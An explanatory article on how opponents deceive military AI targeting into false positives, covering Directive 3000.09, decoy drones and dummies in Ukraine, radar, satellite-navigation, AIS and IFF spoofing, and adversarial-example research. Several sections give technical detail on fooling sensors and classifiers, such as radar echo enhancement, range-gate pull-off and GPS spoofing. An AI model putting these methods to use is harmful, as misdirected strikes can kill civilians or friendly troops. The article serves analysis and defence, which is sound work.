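# Deceiving military AI into firing on the wrong target

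## How AI takes part in a decision to fire

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search drone video, satellite images, radar returns and other data for targets. The software finds an object, labels it, tracks it, and sends the result to a commander or, in some weapons, directly to the guidance system. An opponent can interfere with this process using something as simple as a dummy tank, a painted marking that disrupts image recognition, or a false radio signal. Some of these tricks hide a real target, while others make the software report a target where there is none, which may lead a force to fire at an empty field, its own troops or a civilian vehicle such as a bus.

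The deployer is the side that operates the AI, and the deceiver is the side that plants the dummy, marking or signal. An engagement is a use of force against a particular person, object or place.

### One engagement, step by step

Suppose a surveillance drone circles over a tree line where the deployer expects enemy armour. Its camera is the sensor. A sensor records only light, heat, sound or reflected radio waves, so anything that reflects or radiates like a tank gives the same reading as a tank.

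The images go to a detector, a model that engineers have trained on labelled pictures. For each object it finds, the detector outputs a position in the image, a label and a confidence score, such as "tank, 0.87". The score depends on how well the picture fits what the model learned in training, so 0.87 often doesn't mean an 87% chance that a tank is there. A high score is weak evidence of a tank if an enemy has built the object to get one.

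Tracking software then links the detections from successive frames into one object with a position, a speed and a history. This filters out brief false detections, such as a shadow that resembles a tank for a single frame, but not a dummy tank, which resembles a real one frame after frame.

The system next combines evidence from several sensors to decide what the object is, a step called sensor fusion. An invented example shows why this step matters. Suppose the drones look at 10,000 objects, 10 of which are tanks, and the detector recognises 90% of the tanks but mislabels 1% of the harmless objects as tanks. It will report 9 real tanks and about 100 false ones, so only about 8% of its detections are correct. If a second sensor with the same error rates then checks every reported object, about eight real tanks and one false one will remain.

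That improvement depends on the two sensors making errors independently. A deceiver who can fool both with one object removes most of the improvement. Shaza Arif, writing in 2025 for The Forge, a website of Australia's Department of Defence, warns that tampered data damages fused channels too, and recommends using sources different enough that an attack on one does not disable the whole system.

The deployer sets a confidence threshold at one or more points in the process. Objects that score above it become candidate targets, and the system drops or holds the rest. A higher threshold excludes more barns and buses, but also more real tanks. Unless the detector separates tanks from other objects perfectly, any threshold will exclude some tanks or let in some other objects.

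US policy sorts weapons by whether a person or the weapon itself decides to fire. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning a person can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

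A weapon is semi-autonomous as long as the operator controls which targets to engage, even if software finds, tracks and identifies possible targets, prioritizes the selected ones, times the shot and guides the munition. AI can therefore supply everything the operator bases that choice on. But an operator who only names a type of target, such as a model of tank, has not selected a target under the department's definition, so a weapon that searches for any tank of that model is autonomous.

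A homing munition may carry its own sensor and recognition software, which take over near the target and repeat the whole sequence. The directive counts "fire and forget" munitions as semi-autonomous because crews use tactics that make it likely that only the chosen targets are in view when the seeker switches on. If a dummy is also parked in that view, the munition could select it instead.

### Where AI is at work in 2026

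Much of the AI now in service is used early in this sequence. The US military's main example is the Maven Smart System. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes it as intelligence and targeting software that gives commanders a shared picture of what intelligence has found, but does not plan missions or direct large numbers of drones in real time. In March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made it a program of record, meaning a formal Pentagon acquisition program. A false detection in such a tool reaches a commander as intelligence or a suggested target, and someone still has to act on it.

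Maven grew out of the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, which the Pentagon set up in April 2017 to make sense of large amounts of data quickly. Waltzman and Szayna (2019), in *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning*, complained that the team had no explicit mandate to work out how to detect and counter attempts to deceive its models. Both were then at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much work for the US military.

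Ukraine's equivalent, Delta, covers more of the sequence. According to CSIS, it takes in drone video, commercial satellite images, data from microphone networks, electronic warfare data, allied intelligence and reports that civilians send through chatbots, and its functions include AI analysis of live video and telling friend from foe. This range of sources is good for data fusion, but it also gives a deceiver many places to insert false information.

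Ukrainian forces already use automatic target recognition routinely, and drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine. But a single small attack drone still needs three to six people, according to CSIS: a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who makes the decision.

Militaries take people out of the decision to fire because radio links can fail. Most drones need a continuous connection to a pilot, which electronic warfare, hills or distance can cut. A drone that can recognise its target and finish the attack alone does not need the connection. Jamming only blocks signals and deceives nobody, but it gives the deployer a reason to remove the one person who might have noticed that a tank was a plywood decoy.

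Russia's V2U drone is the closest known approach to a weapon that does the whole job without an operator. CSIS calls it fully autonomous, but also writes that no one has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy aboard a drone. These statements are hard to reconcile, so the V2U is better not taken as proof that such a weapon exists.

US policy most readily accepts automatic firing for defence against incoming weapons. Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Directive 3000.09 waives this review for operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle unaided, provided the weapons select materiel, not people, as targets. A crew facing such an attack may have only seconds to tell whether an incoming missile is real.

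David Danks, a philosopher then at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in an essay for IEEE Spectrum that having a person approve each shot gives a good deal of protection against deception, where that step exists. Researchers have made image classifiers label a turtle as a rifle, a mistake no human intelligence officer would make. Danks worried about earlier steps, where nobody may be checking the AI that filters surveillance data. Software on the sensor itself may pass on only what looks unusual without keeping the original image, so the person who approves the shot has nothing to check the label against.

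Danks's optimism about human eyes holds for markings that affect only a trained model, but not for a good dummy, since dummies fooled people long before there were detectors. Arif points out that commanders want AI for its speed, and that putting a person back into the process risks losing that speed. Critics at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 also warned of targeting too fast for humans to check, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

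### False positives and what they hit

A detector can make two kinds of error. A false positive occurs when it reports a target where there is none, including when it labels a harmless object as a target. A false negative occurs when it misses a real target or labels it as harmless.

Deception into firing is mainly a matter of false positives, because a false positive ends with the deployer's own weapon striking something the deployer did not want to hit. Camouflage and concealment aim at false negatives. These can also be deadly, above all when the missed object is an incoming missile, but the harm then comes from the enemy's weapon, and it is seldom unclear who attacked whom. A mistake is sometimes both kinds of error, as when software that should recognise friendly vehicles fails to recognise one and labels it hostile.

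A shot at the wrong target does the least harm when it hits only a dummy or a patch of ground. The deployer loses a munition and some time, and may give away the launcher's position. Deceivers have usually wanted this result, and it can benefit them a lot if the munition costs far more than the dummy.

Deceiving a military AI can also make its users fire on their own side. Waltzman and Szayna open their article with a story about a US tank brigade in the Middle East whose new targeting system uses drones as scouts. The enemy tricks the system into classifying grenade flashes as cannon fire. The crews shoot at comrades two miles away, and the brigade loses six soldiers, five tanks and five fighting vehicles. The story is based on a real event, but the real tanks had no computer vision, so it is weak evidence about AI. It does show that trained crews can make this mistake without computer vision,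 so requiring a person to confirm what a detector reports doesn't guarantee that the mistake will be caught.

The last kind of wrong target is civilians and neutrals, and a deceiver may gain more from the outcry over such a strike than from the damage. In a June letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how it would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons and by the recommendations of AI decision aids. According to his office's summary, he also asked whether the department had assessed adversary efforts to "deliberately cause or exploit" incidents with autonomous weapons to undermine US basing and overflight rights. A country that hosts American forces might well reconsider after an American weapon killed its citizens, even if someone else had planted the false signal. Gallego's questions are not evidence that anyone has tried this.

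### Directive 3000.09 and the "unintended engagement"

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or things that the commander or operator "did not intend to be the targets" of US operations. The definition also includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

Friendly troops and civilians whom the system has mislabelled clearly seem to fall under this. A dummy is harder to classify. An operator might see "missile launcher, 0.93" on a screen, approve the shot, and destroy a plywood launcher. The operator hit the object they were aiming at, but it was not the missile launcher they intended to hit. The directive's wording does not settle whether that engagement was intended. Calling it unintended fits the directive's purpose better, since otherwise the result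 of almost any deception that works on a person would count as an intended engagement. The same problem arises, with worse consequences, if the object labelled a missile launcher is a school bus.

The text is clearer on causes. The department fears that "failures" will lead to unintended engagements, and its definition of failure covers a system's inability to perform "as intended or designed". The causes it names include human error, faulty interaction between person and machine, malfunctions, coding errors, degraded communications, cyber-attacks, infiltration of the supply chain, and "jamming, spoofing, decoys, other enemy countermeasures or actions". (Spoofing means sending false signals that a receiver takes for genuine ones.) So a weapon with no faulty components can still fail in the official sense if a decoy draws its fire. The 2012 version, like the 2023 one, named spoofing, decoys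 and other enemy actions, in a passage that the Federation of American Scientists quoted when that version came out. The list includes both enemy deception and coding errors, which matters when somebody has to file the event as an accident or as an enemy act.

The department does not promise to prevent every such failure. It undertakes to reduce the probability and consequences of unintended engagements "to acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, and it rules out the reading on which the safest weapon is one that never fires. Within that limit it asks for quite a lot:

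- Developers must test weapons against adaptive adversaries who take realistic countermeasures.
- AI in a weapon must be resilient against adversarial attacks and spoofing.
- An autonomous weapon that has passed senior review needs a new one if the countermeasures its makers expect change so much that the old approval no longer covers them.

Operators also need training in what the system can and cannot do, and an easily understood interface that gives clear feedback on the system's status, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes. That feedback is useful when something breaks, but the display may well show that everything is normal when a detector has been deceived, because the detector has not broken.

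A larger gap concerns which software the directive covers. It applies to weapon systems and expressly excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. Its requirement to resist spoofing applies to the AI inside a homing munition, but it is much less clear whether it applies to a tool like Maven, which may supply the target. CSIS observes that people still think of autonomous weapons as drones or munitions, and wants the definition to cover any software that can select and engage targets once someone has activated it. That would still leave out software that only recommends targets. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also argues for an update, on the ground that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

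The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and fewer barriers to deployment, but also for robust systems, which it defines as those that maintain performance even outside the intended operating conditions. Gallego doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyse the added risk to American troops. In early December 2026 the January 2023 text was still the latest public version, though the department may have issued a new one quietly.

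## Decoys and false signals

Directive 3000.09 lists decoys and spoofing among the causes of failure, and neither exploits a weakness specific to AI. A decoy is an object built to match a real target's signature, which is the outline, heat, radar echo or whatever else a sensor measures. A good decoy also deceives a person watching the same screen, unlike an adversarial pattern, which is a marking computed to make a trained model err.

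No amount of training will help software distinguish decoys from armed drones by their radar echoes if those echoes are identical. If 40% of the drones in a raid are decoys of this kind, the chance that any one drone is armed is 60% before its echo comes back and still 60% afterwards, because an armed drone and a decoy were equally likely to produce that echo. To tell them apart, the deployer needs another kind of measurement or a closer look.

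### Imitating a target, sensor by sensor

A decoy for an ordinary camera needs the right outline, proportions and colours, but only in as much detail as the camera can record. If each pixel covers 10 centimetres of ground, a seven-metre tank is 70 pixels long, and the decoy can omit details as small as bolts. The surroundings and movement are harder to get right, because a real tank leaves tracks in the mud and sometimes changes position.

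An infrared camera records heat radiation, which rises steeply with temperature. A surface at 57°C gives off about two-thirds more than the same surface at 17°C. An unheated dummy looks like a tank that has stood still for hours, but a heater where the engine would be makes it look like one that has just arrived.

A radar transmits a radio pulse and measures the echo. Engineers express the echo's strength as a radar cross-section, the area of a standard reflector that would return an equally strong echo. The cross-section depends on the object's shape and material as well as its size, and a small drone made of foam or wood has a very small one.

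The usual remedy is a Luneburg lens, a ball whose refractive index rises from 1 at the surface to √2 at the centre. It focuses an incoming radio wave to a point on the far side of the ball, where a metal cap reflects it. The lens then sends the wave back as a parallel beam towards the radar it came from. Because the ball is round, this works from a wide range of directions.

A perfect lens of radius a has a radar cross-section of 4π³a⁴/λ² at wavelength λ. At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, a lens 20 centimetres across has a cross-section of about 14 square metres, while a plain metal ball of the same size has one of 0.03 square metres. Echo power falls with the fourth power of distance, so the radar can detect the lens from about 4.6 times as far away as the ball. Real lenses have somewhat smaller cross-sections than the formula gives. At a wavelength of 10 centimetres, the same lens has a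 cross-section of only 1.2 square metres, so a deployer who compares radars on different bands may notice that the object's cross-section varies more than an airframe's should.

An electronic decoy can use a digital radio-frequency memory to record a radar's pulse, hold it briefly and transmit a copy. The radar calculates distance from the pulse's round-trip time, so each extra microsecond of delay adds 150 metres to the apparent distance. The device can also shift the copy's frequency, which makes the false aircraft appear to move, and send several copies to create several false aircraft. If the radar is already tracking a real aircraft, the device first sends a strong copy with almost no delay, so that the tracking software locks on to the copy. It then gradually lengthens the delay until the track has moved off the real aircraft.

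A copied radar pulse arrives later than the true echo, so the false aircraft appears behind the device that sent it. To make it appear in front, the deceiver has to predict the next pulse and send the copy early, or generate a false echo from knowledge of the radar's waveform. Radars that vary their timing and frequency from pulse to pulse make both much harder. These variations don't help against a decoy that is actually flying where the radar shows it.

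### Dummy vehicles and dummy soldiers in Ukraine

Russia has imported about €110 million worth of full-size inflatable decoys of fighter aircraft, helicopters, tanks, air defence systems, guns and rocket launchers, mostly from China, under a customs code for goods made of plastic sheeting. *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (Brüggmann, 2026) takes these figures from Import Genius, a trade data analysis platform. Brüggmann writes that the decoys now imitate the heat and radio emissions of real vehicles and can deceive radar, and that Russia uses them to lure Ukrainian reconnaissance drones away from real equipment. The customs records are good evidence of what Russia bought, but they don't show how many munitions Ukraine has fired at decoys.

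Cheaper tricks can fool drone crews. In early December 2026, Ukraine's 42nd Brigade published video of a dummy Kozerog mobile launcher in plain view at a Russian position. According to Defense Express' *Russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance*, Ukrainian drone crews search for the source of Russian artillery fire and may find the dummy first, while the real firing position is close by and much better hidden. The brigade's spokesman, Oleksii Falin, also described a wrecked tank that Russian troops had camouflaged to look like the tank that had been firing.

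The brigade did not report firing at either object. The Russians wanted to divert a search by human operators. The public presumably knows about both tricks because the brigade saw through them, whereas a crew that destroys a dummy and never finds out will report a destroyed launcher.

Dummy soldiers are the only recent decoys that analysts have described as likely meant to fool AI. In November 2026 the Telegram channel Exilenova+ published pictures of roadside positions in occupied Ukraine where mannequins in military gear stood in for mobile fire teams, the small crews that shoot at drones. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) quotes the channel's analysts, who called this "likely an attempt to counter AI-powered drones" that find and attack targets on their own. According to Geekweek's *Manekiny zamiast żołnierzy. Rosjanie znaleźli nowy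 sposób na ukraińskie drony* (2026), the Russians have built small shelters, trenches and dugouts to go with the mannequins.

That explanation is only a guess based on photographs. Neither outlet reports a drone attacking a mannequin, so there is no observed effect on an automated classifier, or even a known wasted shot. Geekweek adds that similar methods were already in the news in 2024, and that mannequins can also make a stretch of front look better defended than it is. Russia would therefore have reason to use them even if every drone had a human pilot.

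A detector that has learned to find soldiers by their outline and equipment would probably classify a mannequin dressed and equipped like a soldier as a real one. A thermal camera would show that the mannequin is cold, unless someone had heated it. Engineers could program the weapon to fire only after detecting both warmth and movement, which would exclude mannequins but not civilians.

Édouard Maurin, who served in a command post in the Ukrainian town of Pokrovsk, argues in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026) that deception should now target the whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision, as well as the enemy commander. But he calls the effect of dummies on automated classifiers his own proposal, "not an observed result". He also founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in the proposal.

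Maurin did observe a human reaction to a false signal. On the night of 5 January 2025, he made a fake radio call, pretending to be in a trench when his side did not know who held it. Two minutes later, a thermal camera showed two Russian soldiers coming out of a bunker to check, apparently with an unarmed prisoner. The call took little effort and revealed who held the trench, but it also brought the prisoner into the open under a hostile drone. A deceiver cannot always foresee such dangers.

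Maurin hypothesises that a new decoy will work best on first exposure. Once engineers have confirmed examples of it, they can train a model to recognise the fake. He also hypothesises that even a decoy the model rejects may first use up computing capacity or an analyst's attention. Retraining works only if the decoy differs from the real thing in some way that the sensor measures. A mannequin and a soldier differ in temperature, for example, but a model cannot learn this difference from daylight images.

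### Gerbera and Parodiya

Russia's decoy drones are far better documented. Since August 2024, Russia has launched them alongside its Shaheds, the Iranian-designed long-range attack drones that it calls Gerans. The two main types are the Gerbera, made of foam, and the Parodiya, made of wood. Maurin writes that both carry a Luneburg lens, which makes their radar echo similar enough to a Shahed's for air defenders to treat them as a threat.

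At first decoys were in the majority, according to an Associated Press investigation that Ukrinform's *AP: Russians start using thermobaric drones alongside decoys* summarises. Maurin cites media reports of 50%. Most counts since late 2025 are lower:

- Colonel Yurii Ihnat, a spokesman for Ukraine's air force, put the share at about 40% in October 2025, in Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*.
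- Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, gives 5,131 launches for December 2025, of which 3,065 were strike drones. The other 2,066, again 40%, were decoys.
- For April 2026 the Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* gives 6,583 launches, including 4,335 Shahed strike drones. That leaves at most 34% for decoys.
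- For May 2026 the open-source analyst Clément Molin estimated 30–40%, in Militarnyi's *OSINT: Russia Increases Intensity of Drone Launches Over Ukraine*. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* gives 35–40% for large attacks.

Figures for late 2026 give only an upper limit on the share of decoys. The 433 drones that Russia launched overnight into 1 November still included Gerberas and Parodiyas, according to NV's *Russia attacks Ukraine with 433 drones, 64 of them jet-powered* (2026). In the week of 22–28 November, Russia launched more than 1,900 drones, including 1,126 jet-powered Shaheds, according to h.ua's *83% російських БпЛА знешкоджено за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). Decoys made up at most about 40% of that week's total, and the true share was lower because the remainder also included ordinary propeller-driven Shaheds.

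Ukraine's air force knows that many of the drones in these raids are decoys, but it cannot tell which ones. "For us, it's just a point on the radar," Ihnat told the Associated Press, a point with a speed, a direction and an altitude. The defenders therefore jam or shoot at all of them, so a decoy usually wastes a shot or some jamming. None of these sources reports how any automated classifier labelled the decoys, but if the radar gives a person no information that distinguishes them from other drones, it gives a classifier none either.

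Defenders also have good reason not to ignore a drone they have recognised as a Gerbera. RBC-Ukraine reports that the type can carry a warhead, find air defence positions and record where other drones hit. According to Militarnyi, some decoys carry reconnaissance equipment or extra transponders and help guide the main wave. Ignoring a drone because it is labelled "decoy, 0.95" could therefore get somebody killed, even if the label is correct about the airframe.

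Russia has also tried making a real weapon look more dangerous than it is. Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses* quotes Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, as saying that some Shahed drones now carry mock-ups of the R-60, an air-to-air missile. Real R-60s had appeared on Shaheds in late 2025. Beskrestnov thinks the mock-ups are meant to intimidate aircrews and draw interceptors, which would divert shots from other drones. He gives no example of that happening.

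Current decoys may be losing some of their value. *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX* (Welsch, 2026) reports that the newer jet-powered Geran-4 is about three times as fast as the propeller-driven Geran-2. A lens can imitate the strength of a drone's echo but not its speed, so a Gerbera can hide among the slow Shaheds but hardly among the jets. Jets made up about 44% of the 6,421 drones Russia launched in November, according to *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026). To cover the jets, Russia would need faster decoys, which would cost more.

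Decoys also make interception rates hard to interpret. In the last full week of November, Ukraine shot down 77% of the jet Shaheds and neutralised 91% of the other drones. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, calculates that 255 jets were not shot down, compared with roughly 70 of the other drones. The 91% includes an unknown number of unarmed drones, so it overstates how much harm the defenders prevented.

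### What it costs to shoot at a decoy

According to Maurin, a Gerbera or Parodiya decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air interceptor costs between several hundred thousand and several million dollars. A defender who fires a $500,000 missile at a $10,000 decoy spends 50 times what Russia spent on the decoy, or 400 times if the missile costs $4 million.

No country can afford to defend itself by firing a $500,000 missile at every decoy. Russia launched nearly 55,000 Shahed-type drones and imitators in 2025, according to Zaichenko's *Evolution of threat*. If 40% were decoys, Russia paid at most $220 million for all 22,000. Firing one missile at each would have cost Ukraine $11 billion.

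Ukraine has responded with cheaper weapons. The Sting, an interceptor drone, costs $2,500 according to Maurin, so a crew can fire up to four at a $10,000 decoy without spending more than the decoy cost. Since $10,000 is an upper limit on the decoy's price, the real margin is probably smaller. This calculation also excludes the cost of crews, radars and the many hours spent waiting.

The decision to fire at a possible decoy depends on the value of what the defender is protecting, which a comparison of drone and interceptor prices leaves out. On money alone, firing makes sense when the chance that the drone is armed, multiplied by the damage it would do, exceeds the cost of the shot. If a $2,500 interceptor that always hits is protecting a $500,000 transformer, firing is worthwhile when there is more than a 0.5% chance that the drone is armed. A classifier would have to be more than 99.5% sure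 that the drone was a decoy before its label changed the decision. With a $400,000 missile, the break-even chance is 80%, and a reliable label would matter a great deal. Cheap interceptors therefore limit both the money lost to decoys and the harm from the classifier's mistakes.

The number of interceptors a defender has left can matter more than their price. Welsch describes an acute shortage of interceptors in Ukraine, especially the Patriot missiles it needs against ballistic missiles. A Patriot fired at a foam drone can't be used against a ballistic missile later, whatever either of them cost. Maurin's test for a profitable decoy has two parts: whether the enemy spends more to engage it than the deceiver spent on it, and whether the deception gives the deceiver freedom of action. A decoy that costs more than the Sting interceptor used against it can still be worth launching if the crew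 is looking the wrong way when the armed drones arrive.

### Decoys that expose air defences

A missile battery that fires at a decoy also gives away its position, which is often what the deceiver wants most. The battery has to switch on its radar to engage anything. Other aircraft, well out of range, can then record the radar's location and frequencies and see how the crew responds.

The United States appears to be using decoys over Iran. Its ADM-160 Miniature Air-Launched Decoy is a small jet-powered missile without a warhead. *This US Decoy System Tricks Enemy Radars Into Showing Fighter Jets* (Griessel, 2026) explains that it is designed to make enemy radar track aircraft that do not exist. In September 2026, wreckage of one provided the clearest evidence yet that American forces are using them there, according to *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying*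 (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026). The article links the find to American and Israeli efforts to monitor Iran's battered air defences.

Wreckage proves that the decoy flew, but it does not by itself prove that Iran wasted a missile on it, since a decoy also comes down when its fuel runs out. Iran also announced in October that it had recovered an American target drone, which does not by itself prove that Iran fired at the drone. Trevithick (2026), in *Let's Talk About The U.S. Target Drone Iran Claims To Have Recovered*, thinks such a drone could be particularly useful for provoking air defences to study them. Iran says it recovered the drone intact, so if Iranian crews did fire, they evidently did it little damage. In both cases, any effect on Iranian classification software is inferred.

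Ukraine reports more success. By May 2026 it was sending hundreds of decoy drones along with its long-range strikes on Russia. According to a Kyiv Post report reproduced in *Ukraine Deploys "100s" of Decoys With Long Range Strikes, Confusing Russians* (Low, 2026), Russian air defences spent munitions on the decoys and revealed radars and missile batteries that Ukraine could then attack. Low also writes that the decoys imitate the radar signature of ballistic missiles, which is hard to believe in full because a drone can match the size of a missile's echo but is far slower. The claim that Russia wasted munitions is plausible, but it rests on accounts from Ukraine, which benefits from it.

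A deceiver who wants to provoke a response benefits most from a fast, predictable defender. An automated battery that switches on for every echo above a fixed threshold will reveal more than a nervous crew that sometimes holds back. The US Army plans to use this kind of deception more. Trevithick (2026) reports in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* that deception is becoming a primary task for uncrewed vehicles in the Army's new concept of operations.

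### False satellite-navigation positions

False navigation signals can mislead a weapon or sensor about its own position, so the deceiver doesn't have to alter the target. A satellite-navigation receiver needs signals from at least four satellites because it uses their arrival times to solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error. The signals are extremely weak when they reach the ground, and the civilian formats are public, so a nearby transmitter can overpower the real civilian signals with well-made copies.

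A careful spoofer first lines up copies of the satellite signals with the genuine ones, then raises the power of the copies until the receiver follows them, and then shifts their timing. A shift of one microsecond changes the measured distance to a satellite by 300 metres. Encryption makes military signals much harder to forge, but a deceiver can still try to record and rebroadcast them.

A weapon that flies to fixed coordinates will miss in the opposite direction from the false position. If the receiver reports a point 300 metres east of the weapon's true position, the guidance system steers west to compensate, and the weapon hits whatever is 300 metres west of its target. Many weapons also carry inertial sensors, which track motion without outside signals. These can reveal a sudden jump in the reported position but are less useful against a slow drift.

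A surveillance drone can identify a tank correctly but report the wrong location, because the software calculates the tank's coordinates from the drone's own position. If someone spoofs that position, every target the drone reports shifts by about the same distance. An operator who checks the image will find nothing wrong, since it shows a real tank with the correct label. A shell fired at the reported coordinates will then land somewhere nobody has checked.

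Researchers have shown that spoofing can control a vehicle's course. In 2012 Todd Humphreys and his team at the University of Texas at Austin used false GPS signals to make a small helicopter drone dive towards the ground at White Sands, New Mexico. The next year they steered a 65-metre yacht off course in the Mediterranean without setting off an alarm on the bridge. Both owners had agreed to the tests.

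News reports in late 2024 credited Ukrainian spoofing with turning some Shahed drones back towards Russia or into Belarus. Welsch reports that Ukraine's Lima system made Kinzhal ballistic missiles miss by a wide margin, but he describes this as jamming, so it is weaker evidence that feeding weapons false positions works. These weapons were flying to coordinates and did not need to recognise their targets, so their misses are not evidence that classifiers can be deceived. A diverted warhead that misses a power station by several kilometres may still hit a house.

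The risk of interference with satellite signals is one reason to give a weapon a camera for the last part of its flight. The Geran-4 has one, and according to Welsch it can keep tracking its target after losing contact with its operator. A weapon that steers by camera depends less on satellite signals but is easier to fool with a decoy such as an inflatable tank.

### Ships and aircraft that exist only as messages

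Most large ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which exists to prevent collisions. Nothing in a message proves that it came from the ship it names. Shore stations and satellites collect the messages, and websites turn them into public maps. A deceiver can transmit a false message by radio or send it directly to one of the websites.

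In 2021 Bjorn Bergman, an analyst who worked with the environmental groups SkyTruth and Global Fishing Watch, found false tracks for about 100 warships, including American, Russian and European ones. The tracks dated back to August 2020, and some showed ships approaching foreign naval bases. Bergman compared suspicious tracks with satellite images and found open water where the tracks placed the ships. He did not establish who had made the false tracks.

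In the best-known example, from June 2021, false AIS ship-tracking data showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate HNLMS Evertsen leaving Odesa at night and sailing to within about two nautical miles of the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. Webcams showed both ships tied up in Odesa the whole time. A few days later Defender did sail past Crimea, and Russia said it had fired warning shots, which Britain denied.

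Nobody is known to have fired at a ship because of a false track, and Bergman's work did not examine how military software handled such tracks. A crew with radar would notice that no echo matched the message, but software that compiles a picture from public data has no echo to compare. It may also count several websites as independent sources when they all copied the same false message. The most likely result is a diverted patrol, but if a real, harmless ship were near the false position, the people aboard could be fired on.

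Aircraft have a similar system, called ADS-B, in which each aircraft broadcasts its position about once a second. These messages also carry no proof of origin. In 2012 the security researchers Andrei Costin and Aurélien Francillon used inexpensive radio equipment to show that an attacker could broadcast messages from aircraft that did not exist. Detecting a false aircraft by timing requires more than one ground receiver. The receivers compare when the message reached each of them, since a transmitter on a hill produces different delays from an aircraft at 10,000 metres.

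### False answers to "friend or foe?"

Military aircraft carry a transponder for identification friend or foe (IFF). A radar crew sends a coded question by radio, and a friendly transponder automatically sends a coded answer. An enemy who forges the answer or replays a recording of a genuine one will pass as a friend. The newest Western standard, Mode 5, encrypts the exchange and ties each answer to the time of day, so a recording soon becomes useless.

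A forged reply to an identification query produces a false negative, but a false query can be more useful to the side that wants to shoot. During the Vietnam War, some American F-4 fighters carried equipment called Combat Tree, which sent false queries to the identification transponders on North Vietnamese MiGs. The transponders replied automatically, with no classifier involved, so American crews could identify distant MiGs before seeing them. The replies led the crews to fire on pilots who had relied on the transponders.

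Making a friendly aircraft look hostile is harder, because IFF has no answer that means "enemy". An aircraft either gives a valid answer or doesn't, and a broken transponder or the wrong code can also explain a missing one. The deceiver's best hope is to jam the answer. If the deployer's rules have the software count silence as evidence of an enemy, the friendly crew is in danger even though nobody has sent a false signal.

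## How adversarial patterns and tampered training data work

An adversarial pattern exploits the way a model processes images, so it does not have to resemble a target. A marking on the roof of a bus may look merely odd to a person but cause the model to classify the bus as a missile launcher. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an essay on threats to NATO missions, Alhajjar (2022) points out that engineers did not design machine learning to compete with intelligent opponents.

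### Features that people cannot see

During training, software adjusts a model's weights, the numbers inside it, until the model's labels match the ones on the training pictures. The model can learn to use any pattern that tends to appear with the label "tank", whether that is a turret, tracks, or a faint texture that no person would notice. Researchers call such a pattern a feature.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) separates features that survive tampering from those that do not. Suppose y is +1 for a tank and −1 for anything else, and f(x) is the strength of a feature in image x, measured from the feature's average. The feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive after an opponent makes the most damaging small change to every image. A useful, non-robust feature helps classify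 ordinary images, but an opponent can reverse it with a change too small to see.

To test whether models really use such features, the team took small photographs in ten classes and altered each one slightly so that an existing model gave it a wrong label. They then recorded that wrong label as the correct one, so the pictures looked mislabelled to a person. In one version, each class was always paired with the same wrong label, so everything a person could see pointed to the wrong answer. A new model trained on these pictures still labelled 43.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly, when guessing would give 10%. It must have learned from the alterations, so they carried real information about the classes.

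Tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large effect. For example, a hypothetical model might multiply each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and add the results. An opponent who knows the weights can raise the score by 1 by adding 0.01 to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracting 0.01 from every pixel with a negative one. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and typically changes the score by about 0.01. A model can therefore work well despite dust and camera noise and still fail when an opponent adds a computed pattern.

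Brittle features are probably not the only cause. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) argue that the way networks store information also makes them vulnerable. A network usually represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap and activating one partly activates others. Ordinary images activate few concepts at once, which keeps the interference small, but an attacker can activate combinations that no natural image does. When the team gave a simple model as many dimensions as classes, the overlap disappeared and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. They conclude that overlap is enough to make a model vulnerable, but they do not conclude that it causes every vulnerability. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments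 on toy models and a standard image classifier.

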